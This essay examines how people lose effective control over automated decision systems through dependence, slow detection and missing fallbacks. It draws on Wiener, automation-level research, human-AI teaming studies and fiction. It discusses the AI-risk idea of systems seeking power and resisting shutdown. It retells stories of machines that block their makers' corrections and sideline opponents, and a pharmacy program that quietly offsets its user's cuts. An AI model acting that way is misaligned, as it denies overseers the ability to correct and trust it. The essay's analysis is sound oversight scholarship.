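# Losing Control by Handing Decisions to Automated Systems

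## What does it take to control an automated system?

An automated decision system is software or a machine that selects an action or makes a judgement in place of a person. A thermostat is a simple example, while autopilots, credit-scoring programs and AI agents that answer a manager's mail are more complex. People hand decisions to these systems for speed, cost or accuracy. Some later find that they cannot check the system's work, correct it or manage without it, even though they still have the right to switch it off.

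In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice to describe the problem of controlling an automated system. A boy uses his absent master's magic to make a broom carry water, cannot make it stop, and is close to drowning when the master comes home. Wiener added that even if the boy could have looked up the stopping spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it.

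Wiener argued that human slowness alone can mean that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He rejected the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, so that people can always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people may sooner or later be able to understand any machine they build, but that understanding can come after the machine has finished the job. A machine can therefore escape human control without being more intelligent than people, if it acts before they understand what it is doing. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall too late will hit it despite being more intelligent than the car.

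People can stop a system without understanding it, as a train passenger can pull the emergency cord without knowing how brakes work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that people can govern an AI system without reviewing every action or understanding every internal computation, provided that limits on its permissions and automatic checks keep its activity within bounds they can assess. Wiener's requirement was also narrower than full understanding, but it did include knowing that something is wrong. He explained this by comparing a paralysed patient, who cannot move, with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The second patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but also cannot stand up, because he gets no sensation of where his limbs are. An operator with a working stop button but no useful readings is in the second patient's position.

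### Levels of automation, and the loop

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described how much of a job the machine does on a scale of ten levels, from the person doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. They were studying how people at the surface could run underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. No robot of the time could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself, so person and computer had to divide the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the idea separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A navigation app, for instance, does nearly all of the gathering and analysis but none of the steering.

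At level 5 of the scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this is a change of kind, although the scale treats it as one more increment. They call the approval at level 5 a gate and the veto at level 6 a switch. If the person falls asleep before responding, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

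The same distinction underlies the more popular vocabulary of the loop. A person is in the loop if the system needs approval for each action, on the loop if the person watches and may intervene, and out of the loop if the person takes no part while the system runs. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car in which all of these can occur on one trip:

- The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change. For lane changes the driver is in the loop.
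- It picks its own route around traffic, and the driver can overrule it. For routing the driver is on the loop.
- It brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. For that moment the driver is out of the loop, though the driver may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

So the question "is there a human in the loop?" has no single answer for a whole car, let alone a whole hospital or army. The phrase also has several origins. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), in aviation the human in the loop prevents accidental harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons they authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning their feedback trains the model.

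A gate is in principle a stronger form of control than a switch, but it is also the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. Watching from on the loop keeps the speed, but it depends on the watcher staying alert, and alertness fades. The same work adds a position over the loop, where people set objectives and review overall performance but see harm to any one person late. It advises combining the positions according to the stakes, with individual approval kept for large sums or vulnerable people. Baum and Laux say that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. A well-prepared watcher with a working switch may give better protection.

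Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow researcher's criticism, agreed that such schemes may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match real-life observations. The levels are useful for describing what a designer has assigned to whom, but they are a poor guide to whether the person can do the part assigned.

### Formal authority and effective control

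Formal authority is the recognised right to make or reverse a decision, whether or not anyone can use it in practice. Effective control is the practical ability to notice an error, judge it, stop it in time and carry on without the system. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. These operators had full formal authority, but not necessarily effective control.

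If software that reorders drugs for a hospital pharmacy wrongly stops ordering one of them, someone first has to notice. A pharmacist then has to judge whether this is an error, since the software would be right to stop ordering a drug that the manufacturer had withdrawn. The pharmacist must also be able to correct the order before the shelf is empty. And if the software turns out to be unreliable and the hospital switches it off, somebody has to be able to order the drugs by hand. The people, skills and procedures that can do the work when the system is off are the fallback.

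Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked when a supervisor can reduce risk and reached a different list of four requirements in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They say the person needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The two lists partly overlap, since noticing and judging both require epistemic access and stopping the system requires causal power. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe a subtler case of the same failure, in which a system's algorithms override people's adjustments.

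Self-control and fitting intentions help explain why noticing and judging fail, though they are not listed separately among the four conditions used here. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The oversight fails even though the information is on the screen and the button works. They also imagine a supervisor who would rather let a doubtful output stand than file the report required to override it. Moving people from doing a job to watching it can make their part harder just as they get less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this effect the ironies of automation.

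The lists differ most on the fallback. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting an entire production line for no reason. By that standard, switching off a system that everybody depends on is also a real option, though a very unattractive one. The distinction works well for a supervisor with a single machine and a spare. But if an organisation has no other way of doing the work, stopping can be so disruptive that nobody will ever do it, and then the off button gives little control even though it works. "Sufficient causal power" could be stretched to cover this, since Sterz and colleagues leave the threshold to the context. Making the fallback a separate condition is clearer, because it depends on staff, training and suppliers, which someone inspecting only the supervisor's console would miss.

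They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are exactly what moral responsibility requires. If so, a supervisor who lacks the knowledge or the means to intervene is not morally responsible for the harm, even if their job description makes them responsible for the system.

### The timing condition

Wiener's driver and wall can be put as an inequality. A person stops an error in time only if

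time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

where the time to harm runs from the system's error to damage that nobody can undo.

Suppose the pharmacy has a twelve-day supply of the drug when the software fails to reorder it. Staff count the stock once a week, so they may need seven days to detect the problem. Finding out whether the missing order is a mistake takes one more day, and an emergency delivery takes two. The total is ten days, so patients get their drug before the supply runs out.

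Now suppose the software works so well that the hospital cuts its stock to six days' supply to save money on storage. The staff are as careful as before, the software is no worse and the pharmacist has the same authority. But 10 days is longer than six, so the shelf can be empty for four days. Counting the stock every day would restore control, because the total would fall to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 days. The hospital would then have to pay for the extra counting out of what it saves on storage, and it may be reluctant to do so if it bought the software to save work.

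A machine's speed is therefore only one reason the condition can fail. Wiener's other example was a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner goes bankrupt, because the owner learns six months too late that nobody was buying the bottles. Six months is ample time to act, but the owner didn't know there was a problem. Wiener thought this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

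When a check happens in the process also matters more than how often it happens. Baum and Laux distinguish two kinds of review by whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect. A weekly review of orders prepared by software protects those orders if it happens before they are sent, but protects only later orders if it happens afterward.

In some cases, such as emergency braking, no arrangement of checks will satisfy the inequality, so control has to come earlier. Wiener himself concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on Sheridan's later division of a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result.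 The inequality constrains monitoring and intervening. When those become impossible, the supervisor's influence has to come from planning and teaching before the run and from learning after it, which is reasonable only where one bad run is survivable.

Over a longer timescale, people also have to keep up with changes to the system itself. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between important changes with the time people need to assess each one and respond. If the changes come faster, people may always be checking an outdated version of the system. They add that this lag does not prove that safeguards have failed, because existing restrictions may cover the change and the operator can postpone it.

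### Malfunction, seizure and dependence

People use the phrase "losing control of a machine" to mean three different things. The first is a malfunction, such as a bug that makes the pharmacy software order the wrong quantity until somebody fixes it. Malfunctions can kill people, but the loss of control is brief if the system gets fixed.

In the second, a system seizes power. It pursues an aim of its own, acquires resources or access that nobody granted it, and resists attempts to switch it off. Much writing on AI risk concerns this possibility. The argument is that a capable system might come to seek more resources and continued operation because they would help with almost any goal. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as conditional, and say it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

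The third is the subject here: people gave the system its power and cannot take it back. Imagine that the pharmacy software works properly for ten years. The hospital lets its ordering clerks go, and the suppliers stop accepting orders by telephone. Then the managers start to dislike how the software shares out scarce drugs between wards. They have the right to switch it off, but they leave it on because the hospital would run short within days. The software has no fault that an engineer would recognise and no aim of its own. Wiener described a human version of this arrangement, in which a clever Greek slave must often have directed the actions of a less intelligent Roman master, who kept his legal rights throughout. In the same connection, he recalled the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had warned that machines might come to dominate people.

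The three can occur together. People often discover that they have no fallback when a system malfunctions, and seizing power would presumably be easier for a system that people could not manage without. But they call for different remedies. Better testing reduces malfunctions, but it may deepen dependence, because people hand over more to a system that rarely fails. People can also hand over a decision without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that those who delegate may keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The hospital could test whether it had kept control by switching the software off for a day, while it still had clerks who knew how to order by hand.

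## What do stories about dependence on machines show?

Before the electronic computer existed, Samuel Butler and E. M. Forster wrote about people who had handed their affairs to machines and could not take them back. Jack Williamson and Isaac Asimov wrote similar stories in the computer's first years. All four explained in some detail why people agreed to the arrangement and why they could not easily get out of it.

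### Butler: the price of leaving rises

Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a traveller who reaches an unknown country where people have banned most machinery. A scholar there gives him a reprint of the treatise that led to the ban some five hundred years earlier. Three chapters of the novel, beginning with "The Book of the Machines", are the traveller's translation of it. Butler first tried out the idea in "Darwin among the Machines", an article for a New Zealand newspaper, signed Cellarius.

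The treatise in Butler's account discusses at length whether machines could become conscious or reproduce, but its argument about dependence does not require either. Its writer says he fears none of the existing machines but is alarmed by how fast they are changing, and he wants people to halt the change "while we can still check it".

By his time people had already handed over to machines much of the work that kept them alive, because machines made food and clothing cheaper. He expects most people to accept any arrangement that does this. It was also hard for one person to refuse, since anyone who neglected machinery or used inferior machines fell behind competitors who did not.

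Butler then explains why the decision is so hard to reverse. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, and the larger population could not live without it. Suppose a country can feed ten million people by hand and horse, and steam lets the population grow by a million every decade. If people give up steam after ten years, one million of the eleven million have no food. If they give it up after a century, ten million of the twenty million have none. Butler compares suddenly withdrawing steam to doubling the population without adding any food. Waiting another decade harms nobody at the time, but it adds a million people to those who would go hungry. Each generation therefore has a reason to leave giving up steam to the next, and modern arguments about dependence across a whole society often follow the same reasoning.

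So the first condition of control that people lose is the fallback, the ability to live without machines. The treatise writer can still see what is happening, and people can still stop any particular engine. But he thinks the human race would be extinct in six weeks if every machine vanished, down to knives and clothing, along with all knowledge of mechanics. He therefore proposes destroying only the improvements of the last three hundred years, though he would have liked to include another two hundred.

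Butler also noticed that a person can have formal authority over a machine without effective control of it. An engine driver can stop his train whenever he pleases, but "he can only please to do so at certain points" fixed by others, or when something blocks the line. He depends on his employers for food and warmth, so he almost never stops the train on a whim.

The inhabitants of Erewhon reversed the handover to machines. According to the traveller in Butler's novel, they fought a civil war for many years that is said to have halved the population, and a movement to bring the machines back then nearly succeeded. During the war, the side that opposed machinery used every known improvement in weapons and invented several more. The victors then wrecked the complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and all the books on mechanics. In Butler's story, people can reverse the decision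 to depend on machines, but only with terrible losses, and the treatise's author wants to reverse it before those losses would be even greater.

Only one opponent attempted a serious answer. He wrote that a machine is just an extra limb. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot that five hundred may own at once". On this view, fearing dependence on machines makes no more sense than fearing dependence on one's legs. The comparison suits the spade, because the person digging decides where it goes, but it suits the train less well, since none of the five hundred passengers can turn it around. It assumes that the owner directs the machine, which is the point in dispute. Even he worried that people who relied on machines might degenerate until the body was a useless remnant.

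### Forster: nobody understands the whole

Forster's "The Machine Stops", first published in a magazine in 1909, is the opening story of his collection *The Eternal Moment and Other Stories* (1928). It is set in a future where people live alone in identical underground rooms, and a single worldwide system called the Machine brings them air, light, food, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures through the Machine, is content with this life, but her son Kuno hates it.

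The people in Forster's story have handed over everything they need to stay alive, along with the repair of the system that provides it. Forster says they did so out of a desire for comfort. The story has no tyrant. A Central Committee announces each change, but Forster writes that it no more causes the changes than kings caused the wars of the imperial age.

Judgement is the first condition to fail. The people who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full instructions, but each of their successors mastered only a part, and the better a person knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's. Forster calls this "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Most large organisations divide knowledge in the same way and are more productive for it. This becomes dangerous when a fault spreads across several people's areas, because nobody can then say what is wrong.

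People notice when faults appear. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which handles repairs. The committee promises to fix the defect shortly. When nothing happens, she threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts no personal complaints and that she can complain only through the repair committee. She then complains to that committee about its own work, and it promises to forward her complaint when its turn comes.

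Vashti also asks whether anyone else has complained, and the committee refuses to answer. This refusal does as much damage as the circular procedure. A noise that one listener hears may come from a fault in her own room or ears, but if thousands hear it, the Machine is failing. The committee could find out which is true by counting the letters it receives, but each person who complains knows only about her own letter, and Vashti thinks she is uniquely unlucky.

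After a while people stop minding the faults. Vashti comes to hear the sigh in the music as part of the melody, and others get used to mouldy fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. But they do not get used to going without sleep, and they are angry when the beds fail to appear all over the world. The committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending, which calms everybody. A famous lecturer says that the apparatus has treated people so well in the past that they should wait patiently for it to recover.

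In terms of the inequality for timing, the people in the story had plenty of time available, because the decline was slow and the final breakdown came long after the first sighs in the music. But the time they needed to decide was unlimited, because nobody who could have ordered a repair ever received a usable report. Near the end, somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station, even though it is in France.

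By then people had also lost their fallback. They could once visit the surface of the earth by wearing a respirator, a device for breathing the outer air. Fashionable thinkers considered such trips vulgar and unproductive, few people made them, and the authorities abolished respirators. Only a few lecturers protested, saying they could no longer reach their subject matter, and even they gave way when they found they could compile a lecture on the sea from other lectures. The abolition harmed almost nobody at the time, but in the last scene crowds in the tunnels yell for respirators as the air fails. The door of Vashti's room still opens, because it turns on a simple hinge that needs no power from France.

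In Forster's "The Machine Stops", a single Machine supplies the whole world. The authorities kill infants who look likely to grow up strong, and they punish serious disobedience by putting people out on the surface to die. Few real arrangements come close to this. The loss of the respirators, which people needed to visit the surface, is more ordinary. People got rid of them because the Machine worked and nobody used them anymore. A hospital does the same when it lets its ordering clerks go because automated ordering has worked well for ten years. Forster leaves some hope, since Kuno has met people who live on the surface without the Machine, but those people had no dependence to reverse.

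### Williamson: a lock that also keeps out the locksmith

Butler and Forster both asked what would happen if the machines were gone. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines never break down. Underhill, who sells household robots in a small town, must compete with a new kind called the humanoids. They come from another planet and follow a single Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They offer to do all of a household's work if customers sign over their property.

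People accept the humanoids because their service is excellent and ordinary businesses cannot compete with it. The humanoids then apply the directive without limit. They take over cooking and driving because both can injure people, and they install doors that people cannot open themselves. Since misery is also a kind of harm, they treat it with drugs or brain surgery. The directive also requires them to obey, but protection comes first when an order would put someone at risk.

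In this story, the ability to stop the system fails first. Underhill soon notices that something is wrong and has no trouble judging it. He could also still run his own life, at least at the beginning. But neither he nor anyone else can change the directive. His lodger Sledge, who turns out to have invented the humanoids, explains why. One of his earlier discoveries had led to a catastrophic war. He wanted guardians that no general or politician could turn to violence, so he protected their control centre against all interference, including his own. When he later saw what the directive did to people and tried to alter it, the humanoids stopped him.

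Anyone who designs a safeguard faces a version of Sledge's problem. A lock that stops people from making a system worse also stops people from correcting it, unless there is a way to tell them apart. If a hospital's software sets a maximum dose that nobody can exceed, the limit protects patients from a careless doctor but also prevents the rare patient who needs a higher dose from getting it. Most hospitals would want a way to override the limit, perhaps with two signatures. Sledge left no override because he trusted his instruction more than he trusted anyone who might later want to change it.

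Sledge and Underhill build a weapon to destroy the distant control centre, but it fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up cheerful, believing that his story about inventing them was a delusion. Underhill, afraid of the same operation, tells the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. Losing one condition therefore eventually destroys the others, because machines that nobody can stop can also remove people's ability to notice and judge.

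Williamson had to give the humanoids extraordinary powers to make this work. They are stronger and quicker than any opponent, they act together across many planets, and they never make a mistake that an opponent could use. If they had been weaker, Sledge might have found a way to stop them.

### Asimov: good government that nobody can check

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his collection *I, Robot*, four computers called the Machines direct the world's economy in 2052, and unemployment, famine and war have ended. People agreed to hand over economic planning because the results were so good. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, a summary for students, notes that one of the regional officials who nominally govern alongside the Machines regards his post as mainly administrative.

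Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small irregularities. A steel company has produced more than anyone needs, a canal is behind schedule, and some people have lost their jobs. Byerley is alert and well informed, but he cannot judge whether these are errors. Engineers made the Machines by using each generation of computer to design a more complicated one, about ten times over, and no mathematician can follow the Machines' calculations. When Byerley asks a Machine about the irregularities, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation".

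He finds that the people affected are linked to the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines, and suspects its members of disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, gives him a different explanation. The First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. Calvin argues that the Machines apply the law to humanity as a whole, so they can accept a small injury to one person for the general good. They have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they are gently moving their opponents out of positions of influence.

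According to Calvin, disobeying the Machines does not help either, because they record how managers depart from their instructions and allow for it next time. Simple software could do the same. Suppose a hospital pharmacist cuts a program's recommended order by 10 per cent every week because she thinks it too large. If the program forecasts a need for 100 boxes and has learned her habit, it recommends 111, and her cut no longer affects how many arrive. The program could do this without any intention of deceiving her if its designers had simply told it to make the delivered quantity match its forecast.

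At the end of Asimov's story, Calvin finds the situation wonderful and Byerley finds it horrible (Deseret News, 2026). Asimov leaves the reader to choose between these views.

Calvin's side has a serious case. When Byerley says that humanity has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never had one. The critic Patricia Warrick, quoted in Aberystwyth University's survey of machines in speculative fiction, takes this to be Asimov's own suggestion that people have always been subject to economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war, and that control by the Machines is "just a different - and superior - form of control". People never chose the trade cycle and could not switch it off. If the Machines replace a force that causes famines with one that prevents them, it is hard to see what people lose. People can also check much of the result themselves, since they don't need to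 understand a computer to know whether they have enough to eat.

The same facts also support an alarming reading. The trade cycle did not single out its critics and remove them from their jobs. People who disliked how an economy worked could organise and sometimes change the rules, and the Machines are now weakening exactly those people. Byerley also can't test Calvin's explanation, because the Machines' opponents would lose influence whether the Machines were protecting humanity or only themselves. Calvin could explain any future mistake as a hidden kindness, so no failure could count against her theory. Because people are well fed, Byerley can tell that the Machines have done well up to now, but he can't tell whether they are still doing well or whether some other arrangement would do better.

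On both readings, the handover is irreversible in practice. Byerley holds the highest office in the world, but nobody else could plan the economy if he shut the Machines down, and he could not show the public that they should accept the resulting hardship. The readings differ on whether this matters when the outcome is good. By the definition used here, Byerley has lost effective control even if Calvin is right about everything. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply that control was valuable only as a means to good government. But that reply depends on knowing that the government will stay good, and the people in Asimov's story have no way to find out.

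### What can a story prove?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued against using stories as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that people who heard about advanced AI brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though they were historical cases. The events in these films never took place, and the films' writers could have made them come out differently.

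His objection can be put in terms of probability. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(story exists | danger is real) / P(story exists | danger is not real)

For most fiction the last fraction is close to 1. Forster said he intended "The Machine Stops" as "a counter-blast to one of the heavens of H. G. Wells" (quoted in Temporary Culture's *E. M. Forster. The Eternal Moment. 1928*). That heaven was either *When the Sleeper Wakes* (Glenn 2015, *Radium Age 100 (39)*) or *A Modern Utopia* (the Aberystwyth survey). Either way, Forster was answering a book, and he could have written the same reply even if dependence on machines were harmless, so the existence of his story should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

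Yudkowsky adds that a storyteller has to settle every detail. Nobody would want to read a story that gave probabilities instead, like his parody in which an explorer carries a titanium sword with one probability and an iron crowbar with another. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Forster's ending requires that one machine serves the whole world, nobody understands it, people have given up their means of escape, and the repair system fails. If each of these had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. A reader who finds the ending believable may well guess a higher probability.

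A story can mislead people even when they know it is invented. Yudkowsky argued that people start from the story they know and adjust, usually by too little, when they should start from the evidence. The hospital in the previous section had no hostile machine, but someone who starts from *The Terminator* may conclude that real machines will be less hostile than the film's and never ask whether hostility is the right thing to worry about.

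Might the sheer number of such stories count for something? Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity or humanity in the process.
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
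- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, and fear that people will no longer need each other.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will turn on them.

Cave and Dihal say that control connects each hope with its fear. "With Folded Hands" illustrates this: the humanoids do all the work, as people hoped, but people become useless because nobody can refuse the service. Forster's isolated listeners fit the third pair. The fourth includes many of the best-known stories, such as the Cold War films about military computers.

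The survey is good evidence of what people imagine but poor evidence of what will happen. Cave and Dihal themselves warn that these perceptions may be quite detached from the real technology. The 300 works are also not independent evidence, because writers read one another. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automation* entry traces the idea of a self-sustaining mechanical form of life back to *Erewhon* and describes it as a constant preoccupation of science fiction writers ever since. Cave and Dihal also took the stories seriously because stories can influence how people develop and regulate AI. Inaccurate stories could have that influence just as easily.

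Critics sometimes point to stories that seem to have come true, such as Forster's "The Machine Stops." According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, critics mostly ignored the story for much of the twentieth century or dismissed it as a youthful folly, and its world now looks unsettlingly like our own. But crediting Forster with a forecast would require also counting the stories that got the future wrong, which readers have no reason to rediscover.

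Stories also contradict each other, including some by the same author. Williamson followed "With Folded Hands" with *The Humanoids*, whose ending "decisively overturned" the first story's moral, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Asimov, who usually favoured the idea of a society run by machines, published "The Life and Times of Multivac" in 1975. In it, people live comfortably under a computer that runs the world, come to feel like slaves, and shut it down. Asimov's stories portray such a handover as permanent in some cases and reversible in others, so they can't establish which is true.

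The most defensible claim for these stories is that they can show a mechanism, meaning a series of steps that leads from a reasonable beginning to a bad end. They don't show how likely anyone is to take those steps, but they can refute a claim that something can never happen. Butler's engine driver, though fictional, is a counterexample to the claim that people control a machine as long as they keep the legal right to switch it off. Philosophers use invented cases in the same way.

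Deseret News makes a stronger claim by calling science fiction Asimov's laboratory. Unlike an experimenter, who may be surprised by the result, a novelist can always change it. Asimov did limit his freedom by fixing the Three Laws of Robotics and working out what followed from them, which makes his stories closer to a chain of reasoning than most fiction. But he also chose to make the Machines almost infallible, and much of the argument between Calvin and Byerley depends on that choice.

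Even a mechanism needs checking, because an author can make an impossible step look plausible. A simple check is to take out the invented technology and see whether the step still works with ordinary people and offices. Forster's complaints procedure passes easily, because any organisation could send complaints to the department they concern and tell nobody how many it had received. His respirators also pass, as does the way Asimov's Machines compensate for disobedience, which the pharmacist's order shows. Butler's population argument works wherever a larger population comes to rely on something it cannot quickly replace. The argument is weaker where people can give that thing up gradually, and Butler's fictional author writes of withdrawing steam suddenly.

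Williamson's plot is less realistic. Designers do build locks that keep out the wrong people, but the lock in his story holds forever only because the humanoids defend it with powers that no existing guard has. Without those powers, the story is still a warning to decide in advance who may change a rule and how.

Reading Forster might prompt a hospital inspector to ask who reads the staff's complaints about the ordering software. The inspector would have to visit hospitals to find out how often nobody reads them.

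## Why do people hand over decisions they cannot check?

Forster's characters gave up their decisions for comfort, and Underhill's customers did so for excellent service. The managers of hospitals, banks and courts are under more pressure. Machines answer faster than people, handle more cases, combine more information, often make fewer mistakes and cost less. An organisation that refuses them may also lose business to one that doesn't. These pressures help explain why people hand over decisions, but only some are good reasons to do it.

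### Speed, volume and complexity

Speed is a good reason to hand over a decision when deciding late would cause harm, as in emergency braking. In other cases, people create the hurry themselves. A lender that answers loan applications in four seconds wins customers, though a four-hour wait would rarely harm anyone. Military commanders feel the most pressure to decide quickly, because an enemy may strike first.

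People also hand over decisions because there are too many to check, even when nobody is in a hurry. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes offices where AI agents produce much more work, which people still have to direct and review. It cites an eight-month study at an American technology company, where productivity surged but workers suffered fatigue, burnout and poorer decision-making. Handing over many decisions is reasonable when each error is small and somebody can repair it later. Nobody could read all the mail that a spam filter sorts, but a wrongly filtered message stays in a folder where its owner can find it. If a program wrongly refuses a patient an urgent operation, the patient may have no such remedy.

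Complexity is a good reason to hand over a decision if people can judge the result without following the calculation. A computer may take hours to find a school timetable that works, but anyone can check that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. A forecast of which patients will fall ill again is harder to check, because someone has to wait, count how many did, and compare the count with what a doctor would have predicted.

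### The case from accuracy

Psychologists have been comparing statistical formulas with the judgment of trained people since at least the 1950s. Paul Meehl reviewed studies of prediction in a 1954 book and concluded that the formulas did better than trained people's intuition. Robyn Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even a crude formula can do better.

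One of Dawes's examples was graduate admissions in the psychology department at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the same students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Dawes then put each student's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and weighted them equally. This formula had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. The committee's figure is uncertain because Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate it, but he considered the pattern typical of such research.

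Dawes thought that experts are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did. A formula that imitates an expert's past judgements also usually predicts better than the expert, probably because it applies the same rule every time, while the expert is inconsistent.

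Later reviews supported Meehl, though the size of the advantage varied. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, William Grove and Meehl compared the two methods across 136 studies and found that the formula almost always equalled or beat the person. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage at about 10 per cent, but the formulas did substantially better in only 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In many of the others, a manager might still prefer the formula because it costs less.

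This is strong evidence for letting machines combine information, but it does not show that people must give up checking. An applicant could work out Dawes's formula on paper and point out a mistake in it. If a complex model is more accurate than a simple formula, an organisation should weigh that extra accuracy against the loss of checking. Comparing the complex model only with unaided experts overstates its benefit. Dawes's claim also applied only when the person and the formula had the same information, and people often know something that nobody has entered into the computer.

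### People and machines together

Many organisations show a person the machine's recommendation and give that person the final say. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested how well people and AI perform together by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = –0.23).

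The average hides a sharp division. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = –0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experimental design that other researchers had used for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
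| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the data, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it do not. If so, human review could improve an organisation's accuracy while its machine is mediocre, then reduce it as the machine improves, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

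Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found similar results across 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = –0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

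In medical trials, how well doctors using AI seem to perform depends on whether they are compared with unaided doctors or with the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that AI help raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without one, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those who used AI scored 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for those using ordinary resources and 90 per cent for the AI alone, though the gap between the AI users and the AI alone was small enough to be chance. All three trials used simulated or written cases,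 which leave out much of what a doctor learns from a real patient.

People can catch an automated system's mistakes while still benefiting from its help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines court rulings against people who never answered a lawsuit. Reviewers checked each case against a list of legal requirements, and an AI assistant working alone did better than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who used the assistant still caught most of its mistakes, and they did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. Splitting the judgement into separate requirements may have helped, because a reviewer could disagree with the assistant on one without rejecting its whole analysis.

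### When does a human veto help?

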